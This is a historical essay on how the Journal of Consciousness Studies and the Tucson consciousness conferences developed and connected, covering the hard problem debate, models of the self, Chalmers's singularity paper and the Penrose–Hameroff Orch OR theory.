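# The Journal of Consciousness Studies and the Tucson consciousness conferences

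## Who started the journal and the conferences, and who connected them?

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (JCS) is a peer-reviewed journal about what it is to have experiences, how they relate to the brain, and whether a machine could have them. Imprint Academic, a small British publisher, has published it since 1994. In April of that year, the University of Arizona held a conference on consciousness in Tucson, and the conference has returned to Arizona every second year since. The organisers first called the series "Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness", then "Toward a Science of Consciousness", and now "The Science of Consciousness". Tucson I, II and III are the meetings of 1994, 1996 and 1998. Many of the same people took part in both the journal and the conferences, and for some years Imprint Academic handled some of the conferences' paperwork.

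### A subject that scientists avoided

Through most of the twentieth century, researchers who studied consciousness risked looking unserious. The philosopher Ray Monk recalled in *Woodstock of the mind* (1999) that properly trained philosophers analysed language, psychologists investigated behaviour and computer scientists discussed intelligence. They left the word "consciousness" to political activists and people interested in eastern religions. Susan Greenfield, an Oxford pharmacologist, wrote in Times Higher Education's *The mind's pot-pourri* (1995) that neuroscientists saw a colleague interested in "the mind" much as they would someone who believed in UFOs or ghosts. Philosophers of mind, meanwhile, had little to do with the physical brain. The Journal of Consciousness Studies (2014) quoted on its home page a remark by the philosopher John Searle about graduate students who used to roll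 their eyes at the ceiling when consciousness came up.

Greenfield dated the thaw to 1986, when the philosopher Patricia Churchland published *Neurophilosophy* and showed that philosophers and brain scientists could discuss the mind together. Francis Crick (biology), Gerald Edelman (immunology), Roger Penrose (mathematics) and Daniel Dennett (philosophy) then wrote bestsellers on consciousness, which created a public that wanted more. Steve Potter, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who went to the first Tucson meeting, gave a different explanation. In his report, *Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness* (1994), he credited new laboratory methods, which let researchers observe events that accompany conscious thought, and new computer models built on neural networks and chaos theory.

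Both explanations come from enthusiasts. Monk, who ended his article by denying that consciousness is a scientific problem at all, remembered the earlier avoidance of the subject in much the same way, so that part of the story seems reliable. The part about new methods is weaker. By 1994 scientists could talk openly about consciousness, but they did not yet have much to report. Potter himself found the conference to be mostly "synthesis, proposals and speculations". The best data he saw came from Bruce McNaughton, an Arizona psychologist who recorded up to 150 neurons at a time in the brains of freely moving rats. The work was impressive, but it was about memory and place, and Potter put a question mark after the word "consciousness" when he described it.

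### From 300 people to more than 1,000

Wilken (1994) sent the full programme of the first meeting to an email discussion list three weeks before it opened. *Tucson Conference Information* names five organisers. Stuart Hameroff was an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, Alfred Kaszniak a psychologist there and Alwyn Scott a mathematician. Gordon Olson practised internal medicine in Sierra Vista, Arizona, and Jim Laukes worked for the university's extension programme and handled the administration. Attendance cost $220, or $75 for students, and the meeting ran from 12 to 17 April in an auditorium of the university's health sciences centre.

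The programme lists 46 talks. Speakers covered the philosophy of mind, the self-awareness of people with Alzheimer's disease, patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the brain's hemispheres, artificial neural networks, meditation, and quantum theory, which had its own morning session. The organisers ran no parallel sessions, so everyone could hear every talk. Potter put the attendance at about 300 and found the room packed and the coffee breaks claustrophobic. He liked the mixture on the whole, but he noticed a fairly large group interested in the paranormal and wished that the organisers had weeded out "a few of the more flaky posters and talks". He was also sorry that several famous people were absent, among them Dennett, Searle, Crick and the Churchlands.

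Two years later, Dennett spoke at the second conference. Over 1,000 delegates queued outside a Tucson music hall, according to Times Higher Education's *Heated debates on the mind* (1996), and Britain sent the most delegates and speakers after the United States. The newspaper had an interest in the event because it was running live internet coverage from the hall, but a threefold increase in attendance since the first conference fits the move from a medical school auditorium to a concert venue. Hameroff, who chaired the scientific program committee, announced in his opening speech that the university was trying to set up a centre for consciousness studies with outside backers. He was already wary of large conferences, and had stopped going to the annual meetings of the main neuroscience society because, at 25,000 delegates, they were "just too big".

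Hameroff was the constant figure on the Arizona side. He came to the study of consciousness from anaesthesia, and his 1994 talk dealt with anaesthetics and the changing shapes of proteins. By 1996 he was working closely with Penrose on a theory, later known as Orch OR, that places conscious moments in quantum events inside neurons. He ran the Arizona programme with others. In the 1999 issue of the University of Arizona newsletter *Consciousness Bulletin*, Kaszniak signs as director of the programme, then called simply Consciousness Studies, and Hameroff and Scott appear as associate directors. Besides holding conferences, the programme by then gave research grants of $10,000 to $20,000, sold web courses at $150 each and ran an email list on quantum approaches to the mind with over 650 subscribers.

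### The founding of the journal

Imprint Academic was based in Thorverton, a village near Exeter in south-west England, and Keith Sutherland was its publisher. He occasionally wrote for the journal, including a personal account of Tucson III, but the editors in contemporary listings were Joseph Goguen and Robert Forman. Forman, a scholar of mysticism, was executive editor. Monk names a third editor, Jonathan Shear, who wrote about meditation and the self, and mentions an unnamed clergyman among the others. The first issue must have come out after the April conference, because it contained a report on it.

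Goguen, a computer scientist born in 1941, was an unlikely person to run the journal. He held research posts at IBM and SRI International and professorships at Oxford and then at the University of California, San Diego. In the 1960s he worked on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. In the 1970s he helped develop an algebraic way of defining data types by the equations their operations obey, regardless of how a machine stores the data. His department's *In Memoriam* page at UC San Diego credits him with originating the OBJ family of programming languages and calls him the "founder and editor-in-chief" of JCS.

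His UC San Diego web page, *Social Aspects of Information Technology*, helps explain what drew a man with that record to consciousness. He wanted to know what values people build into software, mathematics and music without stating them. He studied the stories and jokes that employees of a small recruitment firm told on their breaks, and he taught courses on the sociology of technology. He also edited two collections on art and the brain for JCS, in 1999 and 2000. None of this was laboratory work on consciousness, but a journal that invited submissions from every discipline may have benefited from an editor who belonged to none of the competing camps.

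The journal's stated aim was to let researchers in those disciplines read one another's work. On its home page, the editors promised "serious peer-reviewed scientific and humanistic papers in non-technical language", and they designed the refereeing to match. Greenfield wrote in her Times Higher Education review that a submission went first to a general reader, who judged whether it suited a wide audience, and went on to an expert in its field only if it passed. A technically excellent paper could therefore be rejected before any specialist saw it if outsiders could not follow it. Only the specialist checked whether a readable paper was correct.

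In the first issue the editors divided the journal's subject matter into four areas: psychology and neurophysiology; non-reductionist approaches, such as those that draw on quantum theory; the theory of knowledge; and ethical, spiritual and social questions. They also tried to sort the papers into "theoretical" and "empirical", but gave that up within a year. Interviews, opinion pieces, letters and long book reviews filled the rest of each issue. Greenfield praised the journal warmly, and had a personal reason to. She wrote that when she saw the flier for the first issue, she could not believe that enough other people shared her interest.

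The journal grew faster than its reviewers noticed. The listing under Greenfield's article, from December 1995, gives two issues a year at £15 for individuals and £28 for institutions, but the 1995 volume had at least four issues. Monk's article of February 1999 lists four issues a year, at £37 and £60. That count was also out of date, or soon would be. UC San Diego's page for Goguen dates a double issue, volume 6, number 6/7, to June and July 1999, which means that Imprint Academic had switched to monthly numbering and was combining some months. Reference listings today describe the journal as bimonthly.

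Goguen edited JCS until he died on 3 July 2006. The philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle succeeded him, and current reference listings still name her as editor. She had known both the journal and the conferences from early on. On the second morning of Tucson I, when she taught at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, she spoke on the binding problem, the question of how the brain joins separately processed features such as colour and shape into one perception. Two years later, according to Imprint Academic's contents list, the journal published her article whose title called the "why" of consciousness "a non-issue for materialists". The founding editors leaned the other way, but her scepticism evidently did not stop her from becoming editor.

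### The working arrangements

By the end of the 1990s the journal's publisher, Keith Sutherland, had a formal part in running the conference. The announcement of Tucson 2000 in the University of Arizona's bulletin lists him as "Publisher, Journal of Consciousness Studies" among the eight members of the scientific program committee. The other seven are researchers, including Hameroff, Kaszniak, Scott and the philosopher David Chalmers.

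Anyone who wanted to speak at that meeting had to send an abstract of up to 500 words by 15 October 1999. Abstracts went to an email address at Imprint Academic or, failing that, by post to Sutherland in Thorverton, rather than to Arizona. The organisers promised to tell authors the outcome by 1 December. The abstracts were then to appear as a special issue of JCS, which would be given to every delegate at the conference and paid for through the registration fee. This was valuable to the publisher because everyone who attended would get a copy of the journal.

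In 1994 the conference organisers handed out the abstracts themselves, in a binder with the programme. For Tucson III, in 1998, Imprint Academic published them as *Consciousness Research Abstracts*; Goguen's own talk, "Poetry, Mechanism and Consciousness", is number 46. The special issue of 2000 brought the abstracts under the journal's name. It is less clear how long this continued. The University of Arizona's archive has a file of abstracts for the 2008 conference whose name marks it as the final version for JCS, which suggests, but does not prove, that the journal was still publishing them. For the 2010 conference, the Center for Consciousness Studies' call for papers, *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, directed authors to the centre's own website.

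The 1999 bulletin also had a full page on the journal's publications: an issue on art and the brain at $19.95, a collection on the self, and *The View from Within*, a volume on disciplined ways of observing one's own experience. For enquiries, the page gave the postal address of Consciousness Studies in the Department of Psychology at Arizona and the telephone number of the publisher, Imprint Academic, in England.

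Several people had a part on both sides:

| Person | At the conferences | At the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Keith Sutherland | Program committee and recipient of abstracts, Tucson 2000 | Publisher |
| Joseph Goguen | Speaker, 1998 | Editor, 1994–2006 |
| Valerie Hardcastle | Speaker, 1994 | Author, 1996; editor from 2006 |
| Stuart Hameroff | Organiser, 1994; chair of program committee, 1996; committee member, 2000 | Author, 1996 and 2014 |
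| David Chalmers | Speaker, 1994 and 1996; program committee, 2000 | Author, 1995 |
| Jean Burns, Chris Clarke, Chris Nunn | Posters, 1994 | Authors, first volume and 2014 |

The last row is based on the journal's twentieth anniversary issue. In her introduction, *Looking Back, Looking Forward, and a Challenge*, Hardcastle (2014) explains that the journal had invited the contributors to its first volume to write again. The issue's contents list, from Imprint Academic, includes Hameroff, Forman and Shear, as well as Burns, Clarke and Nunn, whose names were all on posters at Tucson I.

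The table also shows that no organiser of the 1994 conference edited the journal, and that neither Goguen nor Forman helped to organise that conference. Greenfield wrote that the journal's editorial board included an anaesthesiologist. She gave no names, but this suggests Hameroff. When the Arizona committee wanted someone from JCS in 1999, it chose the publisher and none of the editors. That fits the work, which was collecting and printing several hundred words from each of a great many people.

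### Separate owners, and a different publisher for the papers

Despite this cooperation, the conferences still belonged to the university and the journal to Imprint Academic. No contract between them or record of a payment has come to light. The announcement of Tucson 2000 lists two outside supporters, and Imprint Academic is not one of them. Some money probably changed hands, because somebody had to pay for the copies that the registration fee covered, but the bulletin gives neither a price nor terms.

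The conference organisers also took their most substantial product, the books of conference papers, to MIT Press, a far larger and better-known academic publisher than Imprint Academic. At the first meeting they announced a book of the complete papers, and Potter wrote that he would not hold his breath. Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott (1996) published it two years later as the 790-page *Toward a Science of Consciousness*. Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott (1998) published the second conference's book with MIT Press, again after two years, and a third volume followed in 1999. The university's web archive, on a page called *Quantum Mind List Serv Discussions*, describes the MIT Press volumes as selected papers, so the organisers chose which papers to include.

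JCS therefore published the short abstracts, which anyone on the programme could expect to see in print, while MIT Press published the chosen papers. But two years was a long wait for anyone who wanted to answer a talk. Greenfield thought the journal's great advantage was speed, because its authors could attack a theory in one issue and read the reply in the next, which was impossible "over the time frames needed to write and publish entire books".

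## How did talks at Tucson become debates in the journal, and did it also work the other way?

Monk wrote in 1999 that JCS was "content to have its agenda set by whatever happens at Tucson". His main examples were the hard problem of consciousness and the nature of the self, and he traced each from a Tucson talk to a run of special issues. He was right that the hard problem debate started at Tucson, but the dates suggest that the debate about the self started in the journal and then moved to the conference.

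### From a talk to a paper

David Chalmers spoke at Tucson I in 1994. The following year JCS printed his *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which Monk describes as Chalmers's contribution to that meeting. Chalmers did not mention the conference in his first-page acknowledgements, but the organisers' book of papers from Tucson I also includes the article, so Monk is almost certainly right.

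Chalmers split the problems of consciousness into two kinds. The "easy" problems are those that the standard methods of cognitive science seem able to solve. They include how a system tells stimuli apart, integrates information, reports its own states, directs its attention and controls its behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. He expected them to take a century or two of difficult work, but he called them easy because researchers know what an answer would look like. Each concerns a function, by which he meant any causal role in producing behaviour, and researchers explain a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it.

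The hard problem is why experience accompanies any of this. When light of a certain wavelength reaches the eye, the brain classifies it, and the person also has a sensation of vivid red. Chalmers argued that someone could know every mechanism involved and still sensibly ask why the processing does not go on "in the dark". He contrasted experience with the gene. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", whereas the same complaint about experience involves no misunderstanding.

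Chalmers then applied the argument to existing theories. Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind the colour and shape of an object together. Chalmers wrote that even if this were correct, it would explain binding, and perhaps some kinds of memory, but not why anyone experiences what the brain has bound. He made the same objection to the psychologist Bernard Baars, who held that the contents of consciousness are whatever information the brain broadcasts widely to its specialised processors. He also made it to theories based on chaos or quantum mechanics. He argued that a physical theory describes structures and how they change, so one can derive only more structure and change from it. He thought one can coherently imagine any physical process happening without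 experience.

Chalmers's own proposal was to treat experience as a basic feature of the world instead of trying to derive it from anything else. Nineteenth-century physicists had done the same with electric charge when they could not explain electromagnetism mechanically. He also wanted laws that connect experience to physical processes, and called the result "naturalistic dualism". His candidate for a basic law concerned information, in roughly the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense: a set of distinct states whose differences can be transmitted along a causal pathway. Colours as people experience them vary in three dimensions, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Chalmers suggested that this is one information space with two aspects, physical and experiential. He admitted that the idea was "extremely speculative". If all information has both aspects, even a thermostat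 might have a very simple kind of experience.

One constraint on these laws was that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation must have the same experiences, whatever their material. To defend it, Chalmers imagined a brain and a silicon copy that works identically, except that the brain experiences red where the copy experiences blue. Engineers replace the brain's neurons with chips a few at a time. At some point there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. The engineers then install both versions of the differing circuit in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the person can't notice because the processing stays the same. Chalmers found this too implausible and concluded that the copy would also experience red, though he conceded that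 the alternative was logically possible.

### How the journal built the debate

In an early review that Greenfield cited in Times Higher Education, Chalmers had already judged that JCS's approaches went too far for the easy problems yet were "not wild enough for the hard problem". In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), his closing reply to the symposium on his own paper, he recalled that he had written the paper mostly for non-philosophers and had "no idea" that it would receive such close analysis.

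Chalmers's paper came from a talk at Tucson, and the journal's editors turned it into a debate. They evidently expected responses, since the issue that contained the paper also carried a commentary by the psychologist Max Velmans, *The Relation of Consciousness to the Material World* (1995). The physicist Henry Stapp posted *The Hard Problem* (1995) online in May of that year, labelled as prepared for a special issue of JCS. Some commentators must therefore have read Chalmers's paper before the journal's subscribers did.

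Reviewers disagree about how many issues the debate filled. Greenfield announced three forthcoming issues in December 1995, while Monk counted six in 1999. The contents lists from Imprint Academic, together with the headings and catalogue entries of individual articles, give this picture:

| Issue of JCS | Year | Part in the symposium |
|---|---|---|
| 2(3) | 1995 | Chalmers's paper and at least three commentaries (Clark, McGinn, Velmans) |
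| 3(1) | 1996 | Nine commentaries, among them Dennett, Hardcastle and Mills |
| 3(3) | 1996 | Three commentaries (Baars, Stapp, Warner) |
| 3(4) | 1996 | At least two commentaries (Hut and Shepard, Varela) |
| 3(5–6) | 1996 | Three commentaries (Bilodeau, Churchland, MacLennan) |
| 4(1) | 1997 | Chalmers's reply |

Monk's count of six issues is correct if one includes the reply and treats the double issue as one, but he exaggerated when he wrote that the journal had "given up" six issues to the subject. Nine of the ten articles listed for 3(1) are commentaries, but eight of the eleven items on Imprint Academic's list for the double issue are about other things, such as brain scans of verbal memory. Greenfield was forecasting, and commentaries kept arriving for longer than she expected.

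Chalmers counted 26 commentaries. Shear, the JCS editor, collected them in *Explaining Consciousness* (1997) and sorted them into six groups. Six commentaries try to deflate the problem and six analyse the gap between physical explanation and experience. Four draw on physics, three on neuroscience and cognitive science, and four call for a different picture of nature. The last three, including those by Francisco Varela and Shear, favour first-person methods. MIT Press, which published the conference papers, also published this collection of the journal's best-known debate.

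### Dennett, Churchland and the other critics

Chalmers divided his materialist critics by whether they think anything is left to explain once researchers have explained the functions. Those he called type-A materialists think nothing is left. Type-B materialists think experience still has to be explained, but believe that a materialist can explain it.

Daniel Dennett's three-page commentary is the clearest type-A case. He compared Chalmers to a vitalist, someone who believes that no physical account could ever explain life. Monk reports that Dennett also invented "cutism", the proposal that physicists should add cuteness to mass and charge because some things just are cute. Chalmers had anticipated the comparison with vitalism in his original paper, and he argued against it further in his reply. Vitalists, he said, doubted that a physical system could reproduce, adapt or organise itself.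 Those are all functions, and the doubt disappeared when biologists found the mechanisms. Nobody asked why life accompanies reproduction and metabolism. Explaining cuteness requires explaining how cute things are built and how people experience them, so it still leaves experience to be explained.

That refutes the analogy but not Dennett's position. Dennett also said that when he examined his own mind he found only reactions and abilities, such as the ability to be moved to tears. Chalmers answered that this might be a good account of Dennett's mind, but that in his own he found something more obvious, the emotion and the visual field themselves. He cited informal surveys in which most people agreed with him, "even at Tufts", Dennett's own university. Surveys can show who has the burden of proof, but they can't settle the matter, as Chalmers admitted. He granted that Dennett could fairly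 object that Chalmers's arguments took experience for granted from the start. He suggested that beyond a certain point the two camps should agree to disagree and get on with their work.

Patricia Churchland thought the whole question was misconceived. In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996) she objected to setting consciousness apart from attention, memory and movement when neuroscientists didn't understand those either. Her example was a person's signature, which looks recognisably the same whether written with either hand, a foot or the mouth. Nobody knew how the brain represents it so that quite different muscles can produce it. She compared Chalmers's division to the medieval one between physics below the moon and physics above it, which also seemed natural at the time. She also accused those who make consciousness uniquely hard of arguing from ignorance, because nothing about the brain follows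 from a person's inability to imagine how science could explain consciousness.

Chalmers replied that he had not argued from ignorance. Researchers don't know how the brain controls movement, but they know that finding the mechanism will answer the question. They have no such guarantee about experience, however much they discover. This is a fair answer to the charge as Churchland put it, but she also raised a stronger objection. Chalmers relies on the idea that the same physical processes could occur without experience, and she pointed out that being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible. She wrote that Crick had compared it to imagining a gas whose molecules move very fast but which is not hot, an exercise that reveals nothing about temperature.

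Two type-B materialists, Thomas Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, used that objection. In *Function and phenomenology* (1995), Clark proposed that experience is a set of functions that carry information and control behaviour, rather than something extra that arises from them, so there is no gap to explain. Hardcastle took a similar line. Chalmers replied that such identities need justification. Anyone who understands the word "gene" and knows all the facts about DNA can work out that DNA is the genetic material, but nobody can work out in this way that a brain process is a pain. Clark and Hardcastle must therefore accept the identity as a basic fact with no further explanation, which makes it look very much like one of Chalmers's laws. He ended by saying that he would eventually stop arguing with anyone who insisted on the word "identity". Materialists will still think the difference matters,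 because a law of experience adds something new to the world and an identity does not. But for the practical work of building a theory, this exchange brought the two sides closer than any other in the symposium.

Eugene Mills attacked from the opposite direction, arguing that laws linking brain states to experience only record correlations. In his view, they explain experience about as well as one explains why a sheep is black by saying that it belongs to the class of black things. Chalmers replied that Newton explained why apples fall without explaining why there is gravity, and that a few simple laws that account for a great mass of data are more than a list of correlations. But he conceded that if the hard problem means explaining what experience consists of in physical terms, he has no solution, and he renamed that the "impossible problem". This is a real retreat, because in 1995 he had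 asked why physical processing should produce an inner life at all, and his theory can answer only by citing a basic law.

### Back to Tucson in 1996

By the time of Tucson II, in April 1996, the debate had been running in the journal for months, and speakers took it up at the conference. On 8 April, the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the psychologist Roger Shepard gave a talk subtitled "Turning the 'hard problem' upside down", which they then expanded into a JCS commentary, *Turning "The Hard Problem" Upside Down & Sideways*. Chalmers and his critics all ask how a brain could produce experience. Hut and Shepard thought this had the order backwards, because experience is the only thing anyone knows directly, and scientists infer brains and atoms from it. They proposed to begin with experience and ask how physical objects arise within it. They conceded that they would then have to explain how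 to justify belief in an external world and in other minds.

Churchland's commentary also began as a talk at Tucson II. According to a footnote in her article, she ran out of time there to discuss Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows everything about the brain but has never seen green, so she discussed the case in the journal instead. She argued that Mary's verbal knowledge would not set off the activity in her visual cortex that seeing green requires, so her surprise on first seeing it proves nothing about the limits of science.

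Both talks took their subject from Chalmers's 1995 article, and JCS published both within the year. By 1996, then, the journal was supplying subjects for the conference as well as publishing its talks. Chalmers gave his address as Santa Cruz in the original paper and as the University of Arizona in the reply.

### Models of the Self

Monk's other example was "Models of the self", the opening session of Tucson III in 1998. He wrote that it supplied the theme for two more special issues, and he singled out the keynote talk, "The self", by the British philosopher Galen Strawson. But JCS had already published Strawson's article "The Self" in 1997 (volume 4, number 5/6), so the journal took up the theme a year before the session.

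Strawson wanted to establish what people mean by a self before asking whether selves exist. People ordinarily think of the self as a mental thing that has experiences, acts, has a personality, and is single both at a given moment and over time. Strawson argued that a self doesn't need long-term continuity, agency or personality. He drew partly on his own inner life. In the passages that Monk quotes, he reports no sense of his life as a story and little interest in his past, and says that consciousness seems to him to restart repeatedly after moments of complete unconsciousness. He concluded that one human life contains many brief selves, "one after another, like pearls on a string".

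Monk admired Strawson's description but saw no point in arguing for or against it, because he thought it was no more a theory of consciousness than Keats's poem *Lamia* is a theory of snakes. But Strawson's report does count against the claim that all people experience themselves as continuing through time, since one honest exception is enough. It is much weaker evidence that selves really are short-lived, because a person may feel interrupted without being so, just as a sleeper may wake with no sense of the hours that have passed.

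Other writers replied to Strawson, he answered them, and in 1999 Imprint Academic published the exchange as a book, *Models of the Self*, edited by the philosopher Shaun Gallagher with Shear. The psychologist Chris Frith, quoted in the University of Arizona's bulletin, wrote that the contributors' backgrounds ranged from eastern mysticism to robotics. Strawson, who had the last word, called the result "a festival of misunderstanding" but added that misunderstanding was "one of the great engines of progress".

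Tucson III can't have been the source of an article that was already in print, though it may well have brought the debate new contributors and readers, and the organisers and editors knew one another well enough to have discussed the theme in advance. Other details also count against Monk's claim. The first issue of JCS opened with interviews with Penrose and Crick, and Crick had not attended Tucson I. Greenfield noticed that many of the journal's topics came from recent books, with some articles condensing the books and others responding to them directly. Monk also linked the journal's turn towards describing experience to Tucson II, and gave Varela's *Neurophenomenology* as his main evidence, but Varela wrote that paper as a reply to Chalmers, for a symposium the journal had begun the year before.

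### The singularity, 2010–2012

Chalmers returned to JCS in 2010 with "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", about a supposed runaway growth in machine intelligence. He set out the case for it in three steps. First, people will build machines as intelligent as humans within centuries. Second, machines more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, because the method that produced the earlier ones can be improved. Third, those machines will be better than people at designing machines, so each generation will design a better one, until some are as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, and Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was a likelier obstacle than a lack of ability. The weakest point is the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain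 in the ability to design intelligence. He then asked whether people could survive by transferring their minds to computers, and reused his 1995 argument about replacing neurons with chips a few at a time.

The journal treated the paper much as it had treated the earlier one. It published more than twenty commentaries in two double issues in 2012, with a reply from Chalmers in the second. Dennett contributed again, and Greenfield also wrote a commentary. But this time the subject had not come from Tucson. Chalmers explained in his acknowledgements that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a meeting about the future of artificial intelligence, had prompted him to work on it. He also thanked audiences at later talks, including those in Tucson, West Point, Delhi and Oxford.

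## Did they share an outlook on quantum physics and contemplative practice?

Several of the people who ran the journal and the conferences shared the hope that quantum physics would help to explain consciousness, and several thought that scientists should learn from meditation and other trained ways of observing experience. Neither view was official policy, and the journal and the conferences also gave space or money to people who dismissed both views.

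### The first issue

In their introduction to the first issue, which Monk quotes, JCS's editors said they wanted "systematic methodologies for examining the subjective phenomena of consciousness", and they thought that Eastern religions already had them. In his own contribution, Robert Forman hoped that JCS would publish "purportedly non-reductionist theories", which deny that simpler physical parts fully explain experience, as well as holistic, metaphysical and "eastern-oriented" ones. He wrote that his interest came partly from his own experience with mysticism.

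In *Review of Journal of Consciousness Studies*, published in the Times Literary Supplement, Chalmers (1994) described a mixture of papers. In the one he called the most sober, Valerie Hardcastle doubted the evidence that neurons firing in step bind features together. Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons, might explain binding, intuition, problem-solving and free will. Chris Nunn, Chris Clarke and a colleague named Blott reported that recording people's brain waves changed how well they did on mental tasks, perhaps because the measurement collapsed the brain's quantum state. The physiologist Benjamin Libet suggested that the brain has a "conscious mental field", and the psychologist John Beloff defended parapsychology. Eleanor Rosch used Buddhist philosophy to study how people think about causes, while Forman discussed mystical experience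 in the Hindu Upanishads.

Chalmers concluded that consciousness researchers seemed to come in four varieties: "neuroscientists, quantum theorists, parapsychologists, and mystics". He regretted the lack of mainstream cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, and worried that so much unconventional work would lead conventional researchers to dismiss the journal. He found the evidence from Libet and from Nunn's group tenuous. He objected that Hameroff's theory did not explain why microtubules should produce experience at all, an objection he soon made to every physical theory. Even so, he expected the eventual solution to look crazy, so he was glad that the journal existed.

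### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Roger Penrose had worked out half of the theory before he met Hameroff. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician who trusts the rules can see that the statement is true, so mathematical understanding cannot consist of following rules, and no computer could reproduce it. Critics usually reply that the argument requires mathematicians to know that the rules behind their own thinking are consistent, and they may not know this. Most critics had ignored a second version of the argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, called "much more interesting and novel".

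If understanding is not computable, the brain must use some physical process that is not computable either. Penrose looked for it in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Physicists disagree about how a superposition gives way to the single result that they observe. Penrose thought that gravity was responsible. Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places implies two different curvatures. He held that this is unstable and that the superposition collapses by itself after a time

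τ = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational energy of the separation. The more mass is in superposition, the sooner it collapses. He added that each collapse is a moment of experience, and that something non-computable in the structure of space-time influences the outcome.

Penrose had no place in the brain for this to happen. Hameroff had microtubules but no account of how they could produce experience. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, recalls visiting Penrose in Oxford in the autumn of 1992 and working out the details with him on a trip to the Grand Canyon just after Tucson I. They arrived at this sequence:

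1. Tubulins, the proteins that make up a microtubule, enter a superposition of different shapes and influence their neighbours, which amounts to a quantum computation.
2. Signals from other neurons tune the computation through proteins attached to the microtubules. This is the "orchestration" in the theory's name.
3. The superposition grows until it reaches Penrose's threshold. In *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules*, the two men called this stage pre-conscious processing and allowed it up to 500 milliseconds.
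4. The superposition collapses, the person has a moment of experience, and each tubulin settles into one shape.
5. The new pattern affects whether the neuron fires. A series of such collapses makes up the stream of consciousness.

Hameroff then set τ at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, and calculated that one event needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A neuron has about 10⁹. He assumed that only 0.1 per cent of them take part, which gave 20,000 neurons. This delighted him because other researchers had estimated that consciousness needs groups of tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. The agreement means little, because he borrowed the 0.1 per cent from superconductors, and 1 per cent would have given 2,000 neurons.

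### The argument in the journal

In 1995 JCS published "Gaps in Penrose's Toilings", an attack on the theory by Patricia Churchland and the philosopher Rick Grush. They disputed Penrose's logic and physics as well as the biology. They cited, for example, colchicine, a gout drug that breaks up microtubules without making patients unconscious. In a reply that filled the first 14 pages of the next issue, Penrose and Hameroff called their critics' arguments "highly misleading" and in some respects factually wrong. Penrose answered on logic and physics, largely by pointing to passages in his book *Shadows of the Mind*, and Hameroff answered on biology, including colchicine. Churchland was kinder in her Times Higher article, *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* She applauded the two men's boldness, though she expected most new ideas "to go the way of the three-legged trout" and preferred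 to bet on neuroscience.

Penrose and Hameroff returned in 1996 with *Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections*, which at 18 pages was the longest article in an issue mostly about Chalmers's hard problem. They took up the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's idea that the universe consists of "occasions of experience", and suggested that experience might be a basic part of reality. This answers Chalmers's question about why microtubules should produce experience, but if experience is already there in space-time, quantum collapse doesn't explain it.

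The same paper linked quantum physics to meditation. Monk noticed that Penrose and Hameroff cited an internet discussion group on Buddhism for the claim that trained meditators notice "flickerings" in their experience. They calculated that the flickerings occurred at roughly the same rate as the quantum collapses in their theory. Monk suspected them of relying on weak evidence, and he was probably right, because a theory that allows between 25 and 500 milliseconds for an event fits any rate from two to 40 flickers a second.

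In Arizona, Hameroff and the Finnish philosopher Paavo Pylkkänen led a 13-week web course on quantum approaches to the mind, starting in September 1999. According to the University of Arizona's bulletin, the weekly topics included quantum computing, how quantum effects could survive in a "warm, noisy" brain, Eastern philosophy and parapsychology. Chalmers was among the commentators. The university had started an e-mail list on the same subject in June 1998. The Intuition Network co-sponsored the list, but its organisers also invited sceptical criticism.

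### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Most physicists' first objection is that a warm, wet brain destroys superpositions almost instantly. Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, over a hundred billion times too short for a 25-millisecond event. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how the theory has changed since. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose shortened the event to 10⁻⁷ seconds to fit vibrations that other researchers had reported in microtubules. By Penrose's formula a faster collapse needs more mass, so an event now requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins. If each neuron still contributes 0.1 per cent of its tubulins, a billion neurons must share one superposition. Hameroff and Penrose also had to explain how millions of events a second could produce perceptions that take several tenths of a second. They suggested that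 vibrations with slightly different frequencies interfere to produce slower beats.

Experimenters have found that light energy moves about 6.6 nanometres between amino acids in isolated microtubules, farther than ordinary hopping easily explains. Ma and Wang accept this as a sign of quantum behaviour lasting about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance to 5.8 and 5.6 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. These results are encouraging for the theory, but evidence from energised electrons in a test tube falls far short of showing that 10¹⁵ proteins are in superposition in a living brain.

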